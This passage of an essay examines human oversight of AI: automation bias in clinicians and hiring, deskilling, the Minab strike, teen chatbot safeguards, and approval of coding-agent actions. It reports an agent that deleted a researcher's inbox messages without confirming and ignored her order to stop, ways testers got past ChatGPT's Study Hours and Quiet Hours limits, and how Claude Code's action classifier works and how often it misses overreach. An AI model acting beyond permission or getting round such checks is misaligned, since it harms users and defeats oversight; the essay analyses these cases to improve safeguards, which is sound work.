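Suppose 1,000 people have head scans and 20 of them have a haemorrhage. The figures below are invented.

| | Software | Radiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed haemorrhages, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 40 | 96 |
| All errors | 50 | 100 |

A radiologist who always defers makes half as many errors but misses six more haemorrhages. If one missed haemorrhage does as much harm as *m* false alarms, deferring does less harm only when 10*m* + 40 is less than 4*m* + 96, so *m* must be below about 9. It is probably much higher than that, because a false alarm leads to a second look at a healthy scan, while a missed haemorrhage can kill.

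The radiologist would do better still by accepting some of the software's answers and rejecting others, but this takes more precision than one might expect. Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. On yes-or-no questions, person and tool together are right in this share of cases:

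*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A person who checks a tool's answers improves overall accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, where *a* is the share of answers the tool gets right, *c* is the share of its errors the person corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers the person wrongly overrules. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the person corrects 60% of its errors, checking helps only if the person overrules less than about 3% of its right answers. Overruling one right answer in 20 would lower overall accuracy, even though the person corrects most of the errors.

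This may be why human checking so often fails to improve good tools. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to double-check it made performance significantly worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. But these averages don't show which errors remained, so a checker who lowers overall accuracy could still be preventing the worst mistakes.

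### Doctors given wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

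Language models can also explain their wrong answers fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

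Despite the training, physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, and the first group received sound recommendations on three of them. If those helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points.

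But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. Part of the gap may exist because the group given bad advice missed out on help, rather than because the errors harmed their work. Other evidence suggests that bad advice also does harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

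*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to measuring the harm directly, because the pathologists in the study recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's. They were judging whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Switching corrected an error in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. That figure understates how easily wrong advice swayed them, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or already agreed with them. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

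All of this depends on how often the tool is wrong, and experimenters plant errors far more often than a good tool makes them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell after the AI's input in 32 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings but a tenth of the AI's errors. The benefits easily outweighed the harm in this trial, mostly because the tool was so accurate.

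Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the flag. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also did much worse when the advice was wrong.

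### Overseers of biased hiring and lending advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a program that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They then trained programs to predict the results from the participants' personal details. The "fair" programs ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used them and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

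The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with one of the programs. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well. Those with the generic program were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic program as often as the fair one. People deciding alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair program and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one, which also biased choices against Italians.

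Yet nobody followed the programs closely. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. However, the researchers had no separate data for testing the programs, so they may have overestimated how good the advice was. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

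Both descriptions are partly right. The advice shifted choices a little in whatever direction it pointed. People overruled it often, but no more often when it was discriminatory, so overruling of this kind doesn't filter out discrimination. Under the formula above, an overseer has to reject bad advice more often than good advice, and a general willingness to disagree isn't enough.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest this is hard because they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the machine's advice. An employer who wants overseers to catch discrimination should therefore tell them what counts as discrimination and that the company wants it caught. The experiment used artificial tasks with a few euros at stake, so overseers may do better or worse in real hiring.

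### How skill fades

Automation bias affects single decisions and ends when the advice does, whereas deskilling, or loss of skill, builds up over months and shows when the tool is switched off. In colonoscopy, for example, software can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the video, and a doctor who leaves part of the searching to the software gets less practice at it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less distance across the screen when they had this help.

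*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the best-known evidence of skill loss, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

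In the study, unaided detection fell after centres began using the AI, but the study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to use it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but comparing two three-month periods in one country can't rule out these explanations.

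Pedersen and colleagues ran a longer test in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

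The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group's performance after its removal differed significantly from its starting point.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skills because they never relied on the AI, which hadn't improved their results. But the Norwegian study can't rule out a loss of skill, since its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the Polish one.

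Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unaided detection. But doctors can improve a lot in three years, which might hide some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six people, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better.

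On this evidence, doctors may well search less carefully in procedures without AI during months when they often have it for others. A lasting loss of skill is possible, but nobody has shown one in colonoscopy.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities needed to do it well. These are attention, critical judgement, skill in the underlying task and a current picture of what the agent is doing. In their account, long use of AI erodes these abilities, and overseeing an agent is itself a long use of AI. They add that the problem can reinforce itself, because developers train systems partly on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim.

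Mitchell and colleagues give decent evidence that current agents are difficult to oversee. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than they can read them. In one study they cite, experienced software developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. They show that people oversee badly under these conditions, but not that people lose the ability to oversee well.

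The evidence that AI use erodes people's skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result the Norwegian trial did not replicate. They also cite brain recordings of people writing essays, which showed weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. That may only mean they were working less hard at the time, not that they had lost any ability. Older experiments on automation, which the paper also cites, found that people who had been passively monitoring were slow to take over. Those results concern lost awareness of the situation, which people can rebuild, more than lost skill.

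The colonoscopy and essay studies tested people doing a task with AI's help, which is different from overseeing an AI. A person who checks an agent's work closely may be practising judgement rather than losing it. To test directly whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to check them, researchers would need to follow overseers for several months and measure how many errors they catch without help at the start and end.

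Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop a potential one. They have evidence for part of it. People prefer AI models that flatter them, and developers train on people's preferences. They don't show that any system has learned to exploit tired overseers.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but not to expect people to fail. Their advice to design agents around what people can check is sound even if people lose no skill, because people already check badly.

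### What reduces wrong agreement

Having people judge a case before they see the advice is the obvious remedy for anchoring, and it does seem to reduce deference. But it doesn't eliminate automation bias: the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged first and still abandoned 38 correct answers. It can also lead people to make less use of good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's analysis of each case either before or after giving their own. Overall scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who judged first, compared with 75% without AI, and the three-point difference was not significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, those who judged first scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI first.

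Judging first took about a minute longer per case, 688 seconds against 631, though that difference was not significant either. The AI performed very well, averaging 87% on its own, and nobody planted errors in its advice. The trial therefore measures the extra time much better than the benefit of judging first, which comes when the advice is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that when clinicians entered their own answers first, the AI tended to repeat them, even though its list was meant to be independent. All three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that gives second opinions should analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

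Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from wrong advice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. In another experiment, described by its researchers in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation helps only if the reader can check it against something other than the machine.

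**Uncertainty displays** have produced the most encouraging result in tests with deliberately wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information.

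The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights, and its summary gives no figures for time or for how often physicians rejected correct advice. The lights also depend on three models, which may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all three make the same mistake as the adviser, the physician sees a green light on a wrong answer.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, such as forcing them to pause or showing the AI's answer only on request. People agreed with wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply saw an answer and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that sells an advice tool therefore has a reason to leave such designs out. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotation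 between tasks, but give no figures for how much these help.

**Practising without the tool** is a plausible remedy for skill loss, though not for agreeing with wrong advice, and it has barely been tested. The Polish doctors were already performing some colonoscopies unaided when their detection fell, so occasional practice may not be enough. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more of every 100 patients with AI than before they had it, so practising without it would probably mean missed polyps. Experienced doctors there gained nothing from the AI, so they could practise unaided with no apparent harm to patients. Practice is easier for radiologists, who can use old scans whose diagnoses are known.

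### The strike on the school in Minab

Military targeting combines most of these problems, with little time to check and no way to reverse a mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the strike killed 123 children and that a UN fact-finding mission put total deaths above 150.

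The clearest failure was outdated data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American targeting records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images had for years shown a playground and walls separating the school from the compound. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst reportedly flagged the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

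The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence, to help plan strikes. According to Hindustan Times, officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

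Both accounts could be true. If Maven was not designed to detect stale records, it could have worked as intended while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. That would be complacency more than automation bias, since nobody has reported that the people approving this target saw evidence of a school and dismissed it in favour of the machine's output. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

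It is still unclear how much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike. The old record could also have misled planners who had no AI, though perhaps not as quickly. The Pentagon had not published the full investigation when the newspaper reported on it in September 2026, so some details rest on the accounts of officials involved in the inquiry.

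Most of the remedies that help doctors would have done little here. An officer who used the same database to judge the target before seeing Maven's output would have reached the same wrong answer, and an explanation of that output would have cited the same record. A display showing the age of the evidence might have helped, as would a separate analyst with recent images and the power to remove a target from the list. But the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and checking each one for two hours would have taken at least 2,000 hours of analysts' work. The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

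## Warnings, reminders and limits for users

An employer can train a radiologist or redesign a targeting officer's job, but nobody does this for a person using a chatbot at home. The company that runs the chatbot therefore relies on user-facing safeguards, which are protections the user encounters directly, such as warnings, reminders, confirmations and default limits. Much of the best evidence on whether these work comes from an older safeguard, the warnings that web browsers show before a dangerous page.

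### What a warning has to get through

A warning protects people only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, judge that obeying is worth the effort, and do something that reduces the danger. The psychologist Michael Wogalter developed a well-known model with steps like these. *Usable Security Warnings*, a set of university lecture slides, presents it as a way to find out why a particular warning fails.

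Losses at each step multiply. If 80% of people get through each of the five steps, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, end up protected. Perfecting one step raises that to just 41%. (The 80% is invented.)

People often don't notice a warning unless it interrupts them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people browsing normally looked at the padlock that marks a secure connection. It also describes an experiment with fake shopping emails, which fooled 90% of people whose browser showed an unobtrusive warning, 45% of those who saw an interrupting warning in the same browser, and nobody who saw another browser's interrupting warning.

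People often fail to understand warnings because they don't read them. In a 2006 laboratory study, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a warning, and only one person could later describe its contents.

**Belief** in a warning depends on what people already think of the source of the danger. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people consistently heeded malware warnings about websites they had never visited, but responded unpredictably when they knew the site. Familiarity is a poor guide to safety because an attacker can place a malicious advertisement on a respectable site.

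False alarms reduce the **effort** people put into heeding warnings. One study found that about 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false warning because they were badly configured. A person who has seen several of these has a fair reason to click through the next one.

Users can act on a warning only if they have a safe alternative. A browser warning, for example, offers a button that leads away from the page. Advice to tell a parent is much harder for a teenager to follow if they are afraid of that parent.

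### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It begins before the person has considered what the signal means, so it differs from deciding to ignore the signal. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

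Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week but partly recovered between days. In their later three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices, people obeyed the warnings much less by the end. Compliance fell much more slowly among participants who received "polymorphic" warnings, which keep changing their appearance, and was still high after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit at 20 percent.

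Three weeks is short compared with the years people use a phone, and the novelty of changing colours might wear off too. Changing a warning's appearance mainly helps people notice it and doesn't give them a better reason to believe it.

### What 25 million browser warnings showed

People in a laboratory often click through browser warnings because they feel safe there or want to finish the task, and laboratory studies had made the warnings look almost useless. Akhawe and Felt therefore measured real browsing. In May and June 2013, they recorded about 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, among users who had agreed to share data. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

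| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers have since replaced those warnings, but the figures still refute the claim that people ignore all warnings. SSL warnings were the exception, and many of them were false alarms, while malware and phishing warnings were almost always right.

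Chrome also repeated its SSL warning at every visit, whereas Firefox remembered a user's exception. Someone who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times therefore has a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which removed warnings that users would probably have obeyed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

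The most common SSL error in Chrome accounted for 56% of the browser's SSL warnings. Users clicked through 82% of the warnings for this error, half of those within about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the warnings for expired certificates, which were rarer, and took about a second longer. This is consistent with users becoming habituated to common warnings, although the study's data couldn't be used to distinguish careless clicks from correct judgements that a warning was false.

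Two popular remedies, extra clicks and links to further explanation, did badly. Of the people who made the first two clicks needed to bypass Firefox's SSL warning, 84% also made the third. People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of warnings.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its graphics steered people towards the safe choice. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, many more people then followed the advice, but comprehension stayed low. Design can therefore get people to follow a warning they don't understand. This is fine when the warning is right, but they have little basis for deciding what to do if it is wrong.

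### How chatbot safeguards work

ChatGPT is the best-documented case. It has more than a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product test published in autumn 2026 by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

The simplest safeguard is the reminder under the text box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It probably protects users about as much as the padlock did, because it never interrupts them and looks the same beneath a correct answer and an invented one.

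KQ2 reported in August 2026 that teenagers would get a break reminder after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window.

OpenAI uses several layers to detect and respond to distress. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to respond with empathy, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and refer people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate programs called classifiers check the replies and block those that break the rules. ChatGPT can also pass a sensitive message to a different model, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, reproduced in Willison (2025). In May 2026 the company described safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about signs of danger and that ChatGPT consults in later conversations.

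ChatGPT's parental controls apply only if a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts, and the teenager can unlink later. The parent can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. OpenAI also alerts the parent to some signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or eating disorders, but doesn't give the parent access to the conversations.

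OpenAI estimates users' ages to decide who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. Anyone judged to be under 18 is moved to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts content including violent, sexual and diet-related material. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uses the safer settings when a user's age is uncertain. An adult placed in the teenage version by mistake can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

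### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the first rate still holds, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

The same page gives the share of replies that met the company's standards on deliberately difficult test conversations.

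| Topic | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These are large gains, but OpenAI wrote the standards and an automated grader applied them. Clinicians who rated replies separately also preferred the new model, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were hard, so it would be wrong to multiply the 9% of replies on suicide that were still unsuitable by 1.5 million people.

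OpenAI estimates that unsuitable replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how common these replies still are. The rate would now be 3.5% if it started at 10%, or 0.35% if it started at 1%.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. This failure is serious because the people who talk longest may be the ones who depend on ChatGPT most. By October OpenAI estimated over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) then reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again without a starting rate.

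Newer models aren't automatically safer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions on its website, claude.ai, but another company building a product on the same models would have to write its own instructions. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over the previous model in all six of its categories for users under 18, but warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

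### What outside testers found

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts. In *Fundamentally Unsafe*, Harrison Dupré quotes their finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. The chatbots often missed a crisis when the signs were scattered over several messages. OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that the assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, including break reminders and parental notifications.

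Common Sense Media's 2026 test did cover those. Testers ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral to help.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
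| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings didn't necessarily cause these differences. About a quarter of the replies contained no referral to a service or professional, which matters more than the change between rounds. Replies had also become half as long but harder for a 13-year-old to understand, moving from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one, and this could lead users to start ignoring hotline numbers.

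Parental alerts did worse. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for between five minutes and an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours first, but some of these had been linked that long. Weeks of testing on other accounts produced four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious message. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. Four alerts are too few to establish this, but parents clearly can't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

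Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. If the timer runs per chat rather than per user, opening a new chat resets it.

Age estimation can mistake teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days writing about middle school and sometimes stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a system that tracks usage over time, but a plain statement of age seems like enough evidence. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode and unhappy about having to prove their age.

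Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 90% of them while misjudging 5% of adults. It misses 10 minors and restricts 45 adults, so a third of the people in teen mode are there by mistake. A stricter setting would catch some of the 10 and add to the 45. (These rates are invented.)

*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025 over psychological harm. In one wrongful-death case, the company denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. A Florida mother sued another company, Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide. A complaint gives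 one side's account, and even a proven case would show that a safeguard can fail without establishing how often that happens.

### Legal minimums

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for handling suicidal talk, including referral to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. For these users, they must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

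New York's law took effect two months earlier. It also requires detection and referral, and users of any age must be reminded every three hours that the companion isn't human.

The California rule may be weaker than it looks. Common Sense Media's testers worked from the San Francisco area and got no reminder in their three-hour sessions. Whether the law required one depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and whether consecutive chats count as one continuing interaction.

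There is no good evidence yet that either law has reduced harm. California operators must start filing annual reports in July 2027, but these will give the number of referrals, not what happened to the people referred. That number could rise because detection improved, because more users were in distress, or because a chatbot gave hotline numbers to people asking about ADHD.

### Defaults that work when the user does nothing

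A protective default spares the user all five steps. In 2013, when a page tried to load a component from a known malicious site, Firefox blocked the component and showed the rest of the page, so the user had nothing to decide. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning and let the user decide whether to continue. Across all malware warnings, Chrome users clicked through nearly a quarter of the time.

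The best-known evidence for the strength of defaults comes from pensions. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees at an American company participated in its savings plan when they were enrolled automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also stayed at the low contribution rate the company had picked. People stick with bad defaults as well as good ones, so whoever sets the default bears much of the responsibility for the result.

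A default meant to restrain someone also has to be hard enough for that person to undo. Study Hours add a short prefix to the teenager's messages. When testers deleted the prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Quiet Hours shut the app down, and the only workaround testers found was changing the device's time zone.

The most serious objection to defaults is that they take choices away from adults. An adult novelist may want to write a violent scene, and an adult in distress may want to talk without the software switching models mid-conversation. Neither has done anything wrong, and a default imposes the company's judgement on them without giving them an argument they could reject. A warning at least leaves the decision with them. Age estimation also reduces privacy, since the system has to examine how everyone uses the product to find the minors.

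Some default is unavoidable, because something has to happen when the user does nothing, but that doesn't justify any particular default. A default is easier to defend if adults can easily change it. Firefox ticked a box by default to remember each SSL exception permanently, and people unticked it 21% of the time, so a sizeable minority do make a choice that takes one click. Sending a stranger a selfie or a passport to prove their age is a much greater burden, and some adults will put up with the teenage version instead. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that identifying minors lets it "treat adults like adults", since it no longer has to restrict everyone, but this helps only the adults it classifies correctly.

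In 2013, browsers sensibly blocked users from bypassing a warning when an attack was certain, and let them decide when the warning might be wrong. A guess about someone's age based on their topics and login times is much closer to the second case. It can justify putting an account in teen mode, but the less certain the guess is, the easier it should be for an adult to leave teen mode.

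## Approving the actions of AI agents

People usually lose nothing by ignoring the reminder under a chatbot's reply, but when an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder or send an email, a careless "yes" lets it go ahead. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from coding agents, which write and test software by running commands on a programmer's computer.

### From proposal to execution

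The agent first proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a folder. Software outside the agent checks the proposal against a set of rules. If the rules don't decide the case, a prompt asks the user to allow or deny the action. Then either the action runs or the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a rule check in which deny rules override everything else, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and only the remaining actions reach a person.

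The rules hold because the agent can't run anything until the software allows it. An instruction in ordinary language doesn't guarantee this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to.

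In automated action review, a second AI model reviews an agent's actions instead of a person. One example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the current project without review, since programmers can check the edits in their version history. Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

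The classifier uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower pass that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | Harmless actions stopped | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts interruptions from 85 per 1,000 harmless actions to 4, which makes the system tolerable to use, but it lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

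When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### Approval fatigue

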